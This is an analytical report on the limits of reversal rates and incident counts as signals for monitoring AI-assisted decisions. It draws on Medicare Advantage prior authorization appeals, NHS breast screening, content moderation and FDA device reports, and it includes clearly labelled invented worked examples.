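# Reversed decisions and adverse incidents as monitoring signals for AI-assisted decisions: reliability, case-mix adjustment and early warning

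## What reversed decisions and adverse incidents measure

Health insurers, benefits agencies, hospitals and courts make many decisions about people, and they often judge those decisions by what happens afterwards. They commonly count reversals, which are decisions that a reviewer changed after the person affected objected, and adverse incidents, which are recorded events in which someone came to harm. Both measures predate artificial intelligence, and organisations now apply them to AI-assisted decisions. A decision about a person or case is AI-assisted if it draws on an AI system's output, whether or not a human makes the final choice.

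Reversals and incidents are lagging indicators, which nobody can compute until the consequences of a decision have appeared. An early signal is available at or soon after the decision, before anyone knows the outcome. One example is an override, in which a human rejects an AI recommendation before the decision takes effect. The lag for reversals and incidents varies a good deal between fields, as two invented cases show.

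### An insurance denial

A surgeon asks a health plan to approve spinal surgery for a 74-year-old patient. The plan is part of Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65. An AI system reads the medical records, compares them with the plan's coverage criteria and drafts a denial. A staff physician at the plan checks the draft and signs it.

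An override could happen only between the draft and the letter, and the patient would never learn of it. That window is short because the plan has seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14 before January 2026, according to Ernest Health's *Rights for Medicare Advantage Enrollees to Access Care* (2024), a hospital notice for patients.

After the letter, the patient has 65 days to appeal. The government's guide for patients, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, sets out the steps. The plan first has 30 days to reconsider its decision. If it upholds any part of the denial, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer, who has another 30 days. A patient who loses there has 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, provided the case is worth at least $200. The patient may then appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal court. The judge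 and the Council each have 90 days, according to *Medicare Advantage (Part C) Appeals Process* (2024), a chart from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, a reversal by the plan takes about 102 days from the surgeon's request, one by the independent reviewer takes 132 days, and one by the Council takes 432. Urgent cases move much faster because the initial decision and the first two reviews are each limited to 72 hours. A patient who appeals at once could have an independent ruling in about nine days.

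A patient can complain at any point. Medicare calls such a complaint a grievance and handles it separately from an appeal, so a complaint about slow service is not a request to reopen the denial. Harm can also occur at any point. The patient might lose feeling in one leg on day 50, before any reviewer has opened the file, and the surgeon's notes would record it while the plan's might not. If the patient gives up, the denial stands, and nothing in the plan's records distinguishes it from a correct denial.

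### A screening scan

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. Suppose an AI system scores one woman's scan as low risk, a radiologist who sees the score agrees, and she receives a letter with a normal result. Again, an override can happen only in the short time before the letter is sent. Afterwards she has nothing to appeal and no reason to dispute good news, so the decision cannot be reversed in the way an insurance decision can.

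A woman with a normal breast screening result can still have an interval cancer, which is a cancer that doctors diagnose before her next screening. The diagnosis may come 5 months after the screening or 35, and any complaint would probably follow it. The English guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), defines the rate as the number of women with an invasive cancer within 36 months of their screen, divided by the number of eligible women screened in a given year. The count for women screened in 2026 therefore closes in December 2029. At least two reviewers also re-examine the earlier images of each woman diagnosed, before they see the images from her diagnosis.

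A decision's maturation time is the time until its outcome can be known. For the denial it runs from days to more than a year, and for the scan it is three years. A decision's label is the correct answer that eventually emerges and is used to score the decision. The scan's label is cancer or no cancer within those three years. The denial gets a label only if someone appeals or an expert re-examines it for another reason.

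### Three denominators

A count of reversals means little without a denominator, which could be the number of appeals, of decisions open to appeal, or of all decisions. The invented counts below describe one insurer over two years. Only denials are open to appeal.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Denials | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 300 |
| Reversals | 60 | 120 |
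| Appeal rate (appeals ÷ denials) | 10% | 15% |
| Reversal rate (reversals ÷ appeals) | 60% | 40% |
| Reversed share (reversals ÷ denials) | 6% | 6% |
| Reversals ÷ all decisions | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The insurer could truthfully report that its reversal rate (many sources write "overturn rate") fell by a third, that its reversed share did not change, or that its reversals per decision doubled. It denied twice as many requests, and a larger fraction of patients appealed. None of these figures measures how many of the 1,700 unappealed denials in the second year were wrong. To find out, the insurer would need an audit sample, which is a random sample of decisions that experts re-examine whether or not anyone complained.

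An incident rate divides recorded harmful events by a measure of exposure, such as women screened or decisions made. As with reversed decisions, choosing a different measure can change the trend.

### Why organisations use them, and three tests

Lagging indicators are attractive partly because they are convenient. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* (Lovaglio, 2012) gives one reason for comparing hospitals by outcomes: administrative archives already hold the data. Insurers likewise have to keep track of appeals in order to answer them. Lagging indicators are also attractive because people care about outcomes. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005, first printed in 1966) observes that hardly anyone questions the value of recovery or survival, and that such outcomes are fairly concrete and so seem easier to measure precisely.

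Donabedian also described the problems with using outcomes to measure the quality of care. Many things besides medical care affect how a patient fares, and the relevant outcome may take years or even decades to appear. A bad aggregate result doesn't show where the fault lies. Donabedian still regarded outcomes as the "ultimate validators" of care, but wanted people to use them judiciously.

These objections lead to three tests for any signal used to monitor AI-assisted decisions. The signal should track the quality of the decisions, changes in it should be attributable to the AI-assisted process, and it should arrive early enough for the organisation to act.

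Both invented cases suggest caution in treating reversals and incidents as a measure of error. Medicare's guide encourages patients to add new information to an appeal, such as a doctor's note, so a reviewer may reverse a denial that was reasonable given the information the plan had. The gap between incidents and errors is wider in the scan case. About 3 in every 1,000 women screened in England develop an interval cancer, according to *Breast screening*. On review, about 80% of these women had no visible cancer on the earlier mammogram, 13% had changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% had a cancer that most readers would have caught. Clear misses are therefore about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened. If a faulty AI system doubled them, the interval-cancer rate would rise from about 3.0 to 3.2 per 1,000.

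Counting only the clear misses would give a sharper measure, but it would depend on the reviewers' judgement. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020) cites a national survey in which screening units differed in how they classified these cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme and found visible signs in 31%. The nearest English figure, which combines subtle and clear misses, is 20%. Some of that difference may be real, and some may come from how hard the reviewers looked, knowing that a cancer was there.

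Attribution is harder still. Lovaglio lists four explanations for a difference in outcomes between hospitals, and they apply as well to a change over time:

- The case mix differs, meaning the make-up of the cases in features that affect the outcome whatever the quality of the decision. Case-mix adjustment deals with this by comparing the observed results with those expected for the same cases under a reference standard.
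- People collected the data differently. A screening service that falls behind with its invitations invalidates many measures that assume a 36-month interval, as *NHS Breast Screening Programme screening standards* warns.
- Chance produced it. The reliability of a rate is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not chance, and for rare events it can be low.
- Quality differs.

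In Lovaglio's account, quality becomes a possible explanation only after the first three explanations are ruled out. AI-assisted decisions add further complications, because outcomes may be visible only for cases decided one way (selective labels) and a prediction may change the outcome it predicts (performativity).

### Output, use and final decision

Even if the insurer has ruled all that out and its decisions really have become worse, the AI system may not be the cause. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts are wrong and the physicians catch five, so five wrong letters go out. If 12 drafts are wrong and the physicians still catch half, six wrong letters go out. Six also go out if 10 drafts are wrong but overworked physicians catch only four. Or the insurer may tighten its coverage rule beyond what Medicare permits. The drafts then apply the rule correctly and the physicians check them carefully,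 but one more letter in every hundred is a denial that an outside reviewer would reverse. Reversals could rise by the same amount in all three cases, but the remedies would be a better model, a lighter workload and a different rule, respectively.

Reviewers can separate the AI's output from the human's use of it only if they know what the human thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses that first answer to distinguish four patterns. A person whose first answer was right may keep it despite wrong advice, or switch to the advice, which is over-reliance. A person whose first answer was wrong may accept correct advice or keep the mistake. When the first answer and the advice agree, reliance can't be inferred. An insurer that files only the signed letter has no record of the first answer, so it can't distinguish these patterns.

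Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, is common enough to matter. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The briefing also cites police in Durham, England, who made the final custody decisions but frequently followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendation. Partly for such reasons, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, treat monitoring a system's functions and monitoring how people interact with it as separate tasks.

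The two can change together. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) follows AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes, through a product update at the University of California, San Francisco. The new drafts were more concise, and clinicians less often edited them to remove redundant material. Anyone who looked only at the edits might have concluded that the clinicians had become less careful. The paper notes that such updates often come unannounced.

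### Drift and delay

An AI system can also get worse without anyone touching it. Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Write *X* for what the system receives about a case and *Y* for the label. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define three kinds:

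- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, *P(X)*, while the relation *P(Y|X)* stays fixed, as when a clinic begins to see older patients.
- Label shift is a change in how common the outcomes are, *P(Y)*, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before, as when flu becomes more prevalent in winter.
- Concept drift is a change in *P(Y|X)* itself, so that the same record now implies a different answer, for instance after a new medical guideline.

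Drift can be abrupt or gradual, and it can recur. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that a detector that monitors only the error rate may be unable to distinguish a corrupted data feed from concept drift. Drift doesn't always take years to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data that required them to recalibrate its threshold. The retrospective part of the same study needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer.

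*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* represents the delay as a time *τ* between a decision and the arrival of its label, so any measure of accuracy at time *t* can cover only decisions made up to *t* − *τ*. For English breast screening, *τ* is 36 months, so a complete figure in December 2026 covers scans from December 2023 or earlier. If a monitor waits for complete outcomes, its detection delay, the time from the start of a problem to the alarm, can hardly be shorter than *τ*.

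Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, disputes that lagging indicators are inferior for this reason. The paper responds to the inquiry into the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which had criticised the company for relying on them. Hopkins noted that the inquiry's own main recommendation was a lagging indicator, which counted fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries. On this view, a lagging indicator is useful if enough events occur to give a meaningful rate. A fatality rate can therefore work for a whole industry and be useless at a single plant. By that standard, an insurer with thousands of appeals a year has enough events, but a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year does not, because it would expect only about one clearly missed cancer.

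Hopkins is right about frequency, but the argument fits a refinery better than it fits software, which may have changed by the time the events have been counted. MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography supported by version 1.7 of an AI system, enrolled nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Its result on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, three years after enrollment ended, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with the newer 2.1 and found that the share of screen-detected cancers given the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers given that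 score was nearly unchanged, at 45.0% and 44.5%. A clinic that installs the newer version therefore has a trial result for the older one and has to judge how much of it still applies.

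## Administrative records: what reversal rates have shown

Prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether it will pay for care, has produced some of the most detailed public figures on reversed decisions. Almost everyone in Medicare Advantage needs it for some services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed.

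Whether the 80.7% reversal rate should be read as an error rate depends on who appeals and why insurers reverse their decisions. National totals that combine all kinds of care provide little information about either.

### Three kinds of care in June 2024

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked at particular kinds of care instead. It collected the requests that 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, or their contractors, processed in June 2024. These organisations covered 29.3 million people, 86% of everyone in the programme. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) deals with skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. A companion HHS OIG study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers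 two settings that cost more: inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which give intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals, which take patients with several serious conditions.

The raw counts for skilled nursing come from Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article. The organisations denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests. Patients and providers appealed 2,445 of the denials, and the organisations reversed 2,313 of those. The appeal rates below for the other two settings come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last two rows are calculated by multiplication.

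| | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Appeal rate | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Reversal rate | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Reversed share of denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Reversals ÷ all requests | 2% | 7% | 8% |

Skilled nursing looks far worse than the other two settings by reversal rate. The reversed shares are much closer together, and the order flips per request. Reversals per request were about four times as common for long-term care hospitals as for skilled nursing, because insurers denied a much larger share of the requests for long-term care hospitals. Even the per-request figures can't be used to rank the quality of the decisions, partly because of case mix, since the three settings have different patients as well as different coverage criteria.

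Rates also varied widely around these averages. Insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23%, and their reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation from 14% to 86%. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and reversed its denial in 99.7% of them, and that this largely drove the overall reversal rate. UnitedHealth did raise the overall rate, but the counts imply that the other 18 organisations together still reversed about 91% of their appealed denials.

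An insurer learns about reversals on appeal quickly, but the public waited two years for the same information. Appeals over skilled nursing took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* by LeadingAge, an association of care providers.

### What the records reveal about AI

naviHealth, a contractor that belongs to UnitedHealth Group but also works for other insurers, processed half of the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for organisations that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

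naviHealth has an algorithm called nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes how it works: the program compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter also cites internal documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. A further example comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff that draws on company documents. For a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, a naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

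These examples all concern how long a patient stays. HHS OIG counted decisions about whether a patient is admitted, and there is less evidence that algorithms are used in those. A company presentation from January 2022 described a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the algorithm did not make decisions about admission, and that any suggestion otherwise in the presentation was an error. LeadingAge asserts that naviHealth uses an algorithm to determine prior authorizations, but its members are the opposing parties in these disputes. HHS OIG does not mention AI in its summary of the study.

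UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of skilled nursing requests in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The timing suggests a link to naviHealth's algorithm, but the company also brought its own coordinators, forms and telephone instructions, so the rise can't be attributed to the software.

The published counts cannot settle the matter either, because they do not show which denials AI influenced. The 97% is a contractor's result and may or may not reflect a model's performance. HHS OIG asked CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. Such data would show naviHealth's results more regularly but would still not separate AI-assisted decisions from the rest. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a bill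 in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

### How many denials were wrong?

Suppose that every reversal corrects an error and every denial upheld on appeal was right. Write *a* for the appeal rate, *r* for the reversal rate and *e* for the share of all denials that were wrong. The reversed share, *ar*, is then the least that *e* can be. The most it can be is the reversed share plus every denial that nobody appealed:

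*ar* ≤ *e* ≤ *ar* + (1 − *a*)

For skilled nursing, *a* is 18% and *r* is 95%, so at least 17% of the denials were wrong and as many as 99% could have been. Of these denials, 2,313 were wrong, 132 were right, and about 11,000 were never reviewed again.

The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on how many people appeal. A higher reversal rate moves the range up without narrowing it. For all Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the range is 9% to 98%.

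A lawsuit over nH Predict shows how poorly a reversal rate can measure the overall error rate when few people appeal. The complaint, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter explains that the "90% error rate" circulating on social media is this reversal rate. If both allegations are true, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

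Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who did not appeal. If their skilled nursing denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the overall error rate was 95%. If they were wrong half as often, it was 56%, and if a tenth as often, 25%. The appeals data provide no basis for choosing among these assumptions.

These figures cover only denials. The organisations also approved about 95,900 skilled nursing requests, and patients don't appeal approvals. Excess approvals by an AI system would therefore cause no reversals and would make its figures look better. In its reply to the inspector general, AHIP, the insurers' association, raised the question of unnecessary care, citing a 2018 HHS OIG estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. As Becker's notes in *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute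 findings*, that estimate came from a sample, and appeals data could not have produced it.

Insurers look for wrong approvals when these cost them money. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes tests that CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, ran on a model that automatically approved inpatient requests. CVS counted as a "mistake" any automatic approval that its own staff thought should have been a denial. At one setting, the mistake rate was 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions and 5.2% for care after a hospital stay. An independent expert might disagree with the staff's judgements, but the tests did measure a kind of error that appeals leave out.

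### Does a reversal mean an error?

AHIP's main objection to the inspector general's studies challenges the assumption behind the lower bound. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports AHIP's argument that the studies lump together denials on medical grounds and denials for administrative reasons, such as missing paperwork or a provider outside the plan's network. AHIP also said that denials are often reversed after a doctor's office supplies information missing from the original request.

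The objection is fair, and HHS OIG concedes part of it. According to Healthcare Dive, OIG's investigators said they can't tell from their data whether denials were inappropriate, and they plan to examine a sample of case files. But in Connole's account, AHIP didn't say how many reversals followed new documents. If half of the skilled nursing reversals did, and all of those denials were reasonable when made, the lower bound would drop from 17% to about 9%.

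Insurers are sometimes to blame for missing paperwork. Experts reviewed a set of denials for a 2022 HHS OIG audit and found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were wrong, according to a summary by the US physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022). One of the three main causes was that insurers had asked for documents they did not need. When an insurer denies a request for lack of such a document and approves it once the document arrives, the original denial was still an error.

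The audit is the closest thing in this field to an audit sample, and it found that 13% of denials were wrong, whereas 80.7% of appealed denials were reversed. Both figures can be right. If 13% of the denials in 2024 were wrong and every reversal corrected one of them, reversals would account for about 9 of those 13 percentage points. The error rate would then be only about 4% among denials that nobody appealed, against 81% among those that were appealed. Patients and doctors would have to be extraordinarily good at recognising a wrong denial. Some surely are, since a doctor knows when a case is strong. It seems more likely, though, that many reversals happened for other reasons, or that the audit's error rate no longer held by 2024.

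Another reason may be the automatic outside review that follows when a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial. KFF points out that losing at this review hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score, so a plan that expects few appeals may prefer to grant those it gets. Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people on low incomes) and the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review. In 2025 the large insurers that KFF examined reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace. These rates fit the explanation, but the three markets also serve different people who ask for different services.

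UnitedHealth's 99.7% reversal rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. A company could reach a similar rate by granting every appeal without reading it, or by reading every appeal carefully if only patients with very strong cases filed one.

Low reversal rates are no easier to interpret. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, few services needed prior authorization before a pilot called WISeR added more in January 2026. KFF reports that reviewers there reversed 28.7% of appealed denials in 2022, ranging from 22% for certain hospital outpatient services to 64% for medical equipment. The lower rate for outpatient services may reflect better original decisions, stricter reviewers or weaker cases. Upheld denials can also be wrong, and if some were, even the upper bound of 99% is too low.

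Who appeals matters as much as how the appeals are decided. KFF reports that appeal rates in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. The health policy researcher Miranda Yaver told Connole that older people with cognitive decline find it hard to appeal, and that the task may fall to relatives who are new to the system and in the middle of a family crisis. *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, from the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group that runs a helpline, describes callers who do not know how to begin an appeal and others who can't wait for care. These obstacles have little to do with whether the denial was correct. Unappealed denials may be wrong nearly as often as appealed ones if such obstacles are the main reason people don't appeal, but they will be wrong much less often if doctors mostly screen out the weak cases.

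Yaver suggested requiring insurers to give a reason for each reversal. This would distinguish reversals due to a billing-code error or a change in the patient's condition from reversals of denials that were wrong from the start, but it would provide no information about people who never appealed.

### From 80.7% to 67%

KFF's two reversal rates for Medicare Advantage, 80.7% for 2024 and 67% for 2025, measure different things, so the gap between them does not establish that the rate fell sharply in one year. A real fall might well have occurred if insurers had improved their first decisions or become tougher on appeals.

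| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Counts that insurers sent to CMS | Percentages that insurers posted on their websites |
| Insurers | Medicare Advantage as a whole | Six large insurers with 69% of enrollment |
| Requests | Standard and urgent | Standard only |
| Averaging | All appeals pooled | Insurers weighted by enrollment |
| Reversal rate | 80.7% | 67% |

The averaging alone could account for a fall of this size. Suppose two insurers have equal enrollment, and one decides 1,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, while the other decides 100 and reverses 50%. Pooling the appeals gives a reversal rate of 86%, and weighting by enrollment gives 70%. Kaiser probably had a similar effect, because its patients rarely appeal and its reversal rate was the lowest in both years. Its few appeals barely affect a pooled figure, but all its members count when the rates are weighted by enrollment.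 KFF could not have pooled the 2025 appeals, because insurers were only required to publish percentages and most left out the counts.

By contrast, the denial rate rose from 7.7% to 12% of standard requests, and weighting probably explains part of that too. UnitedHealth makes up about 42% of the enrollment in KFF's 2025 sample. It receives few requests per member, so it had only about a fifth of all requests in 2024, and it denies a larger share of them than any of its main rivals does.

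Insurers have also changed which requests they review. In response to the inspector general, the Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which represents Medicare Advantage plans, said that the data were from 2024 and that plans had since dropped more than 15% of their prior authorizations in the programme. If a plan with 100 requests and 8 denials stops reviewing 15 requests that it always approved, its denial rate rises from 8% to 9.4%, even though the number of denials is still 8.

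Some of the 13.7-point drop may reflect real change. Kaiser's own reversal rate fell from 51% to 40%, which averaging across insurers cannot explain, although the later figure leaves out urgent requests. Centene's went from 95.5% to somewhere above 90%. It is also unclear what the insurers counted. KFF notes that CMS apparently clarified only in early 2026 that the figure should cover every level of appeal, internal and external. On this evidence, the drop is a very weak indication of whether decisions got better or worse. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require the counts and standardise the denominators, which would remove several of these doubts in later years.

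### Steering the signal

An organisation that knows it will be judged on reversals can reduce them without making better decisions for everyone. In December 2022 a group of UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how AI and machine learning might help naviHealth. In emails obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a director wrote that the group aimed to make the correct decision early and so avoid an appeal and a reversal. One idea was to collect better clinical information at the start. Another was to "identify cases which may result in an appeal (using appeal data)" and act on them sooner.

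Participants in a follow-up meeting in January 2023 noted that the company was seeing many appeals and reversals in care after a hospital stay. They left open for later whether the company could apply machine learning to past appeals to flag similar cases and change what happened in the clinical review.

The subcommittee's staff inferred that the company may have been targeting the denials most likely to be appealed, rather than wrongful denials in general. A more charitable reading is also possible. Past appeals are a natural place to look for mistakes, and both AHIP and its critics would want complete records collected early. The emails also describe an idea under discussion and do not establish that anyone used such a model. But the difference between the two aims matters a great deal for monitoring. A hypothetical insurer, for example, issues 1,000 denials, of which 300 are wrong. Patients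 appeal 100 of the wrong denials and win, and they appeal 20 of the correct ones and lose. The insurer then trains a model that identifies 80 of the 100 successful appeals in advance, and it approves those requests at the start.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 920 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong denials that nobody appeals | 200 | 200 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 20 | 20 |
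| Reversal rate | 83% | 50% |
| Reversed share | 10% | 2% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 30% | 24% |

Eighty patients benefit by getting their care sooner. However, the reversed share falls by almost four-fifths while the share of wrong denials falls by only a fifth, and the 200 patients who would never have appealed are no better off. If the insurer had corrected 80 wrong denials without regard to who was likely to appeal, the true error rate would have improved just as much, but the reversed share would have fallen only to about 8%. Steering corrections toward patients likely to appeal therefore makes the improvement look much larger than it is. It also makes the lower bound unreliable as a guide to trends, because it changes the relationship between reversals and errors.

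A company can also lower its reversal rate by changing how its reviewers explain denials. In 2019 Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to explain their decisions, and a lead medical director wrote that the changes should be added to improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal". Better-argued denials would lower the reversal rate whether they reflected better decisions, because reviewers had to state their grounds, or only made the same decisions harder to challenge.

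### Automated content moderation

Online platforms also use automation to make huge numbers of decisions, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of the information that the American insurance records lack. When a platform removes a post, it must tell the user whether it used automated means to find the post or to reach the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. Platforms above a certain size must publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Common reporting templates have applied to data collected since July 2025, with the first reports using them due in early 2026.

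The Act also exposes some wrong decisions to leave posts up, because someone who reported a post as illegal can complain about the decision. This is roughly like letting a third party appeal an insurer's approval.

Platform reversal rates also reflect only the decisions that users challenge. Suppose, for illustration, that users challenged 2% of a platform's removals and the platform reversed 30% of those. The share of wrong removals could then lie anywhere between 0.6% and 98.6%. The formula is the same as for insurers, and a low appeal rate again leaves a very wide range. The incentives also differ. A platform can restore a post at almost no cost, whereas an average stay in a skilled nursing facility costs traditional Medicare about $16,000, according to KFF. A platform and an insurer could therefore have the same reversal rate for very different reasons.

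## Incident reports and case histories

Harm from an AI-assisted decision may go unrecorded, whereas an appeal leaves a record because someone files it with the organisation that made the decision. An incident is counted only if someone notices the harm, links it to the AI system and reports it, and whoever receives the report classifies it correctly.

### From harm to count

Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic system for a million decisions a year, and one decision in a thousand leads to harm. People notice half of the harmful events and link 40% of those to the system. They report a quarter of the linked events, and the regulator classifies 80% of the reports correctly. The table shows this invented first year and three possible second years.

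| | Year 1 | Year 2: harm doubles | Year 2: reporting doubles | Year 2: use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Noticed | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Linked to the AI system | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Reported | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Classified correctly | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Counted per million decisions | 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

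The count rises from 40 to 80 in the second year of all three scenarios. If the regulator knows how many decisions hospitals made, it can recognise the growth in use, but it can't distinguish a doubling of harm from a doubling of reporting. If harm doubled while reporting halved, the count would stay at 40.

Reporting can easily change this much, for instance after press coverage or a new legal duty. To tell a change in reporting from a change in harm, the regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on reports, such as an audit sample of case files. The sample would have to be large, because the harm is rare.

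Some failures are also much more likely than others to be counted. Staff notice at once when a program crashes, but a cancer that an AI system missed may be found two years later at another hospital, by a doctor who does not know that software helped to read the earlier scan.

### AI-enabled devices in the American database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and others may report voluntarily. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI-enabled devices to the database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

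Most of these reports concern a handful of products. A system that identifies microbes by mass spectrometry accounts for 319 of them and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63%. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the events to fewer than five devices, but in its own breakdown the four largest product categories account for only 82%. By either figure, the database contains very little about most AI-enabled devices.

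All 943 reports also lack the location of the event, and 298 (about 32%) lack its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. At most 645 could therefore be used to analyze trends.

Even complete reports can mislead. Two of the 943 are classified as deaths, and both concern users of the glucose monitor. In one case the company recorded that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other the user's husband mentioned many health problems and nothing pointed to the device. Another report, classified as an injury, describes a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst's mistake. By contrast, a remote monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

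Babic and colleagues do not conclude that the microbe system or the glucose monitor is unsafe. Nobody can compare the safety of two products without knowing how often people use each one, and a manufacturer with many reports may simply be diligent about filing them.

Some AI failures don't appear in any single case, so better form-filling would not reveal them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly calibrated, but no individual result is clearly wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Drift doesn't show in a single case either, and instability, where two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way receive different results, is noticed only if someone compares the two. Doctors may also find a tool useless and quietly ignore it,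 which gives nobody a reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use, alongside reports of individual events.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), checked the reports against a different outcome, device recalls. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish through regulators in 18 European countries.

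| Where the device had an entry | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

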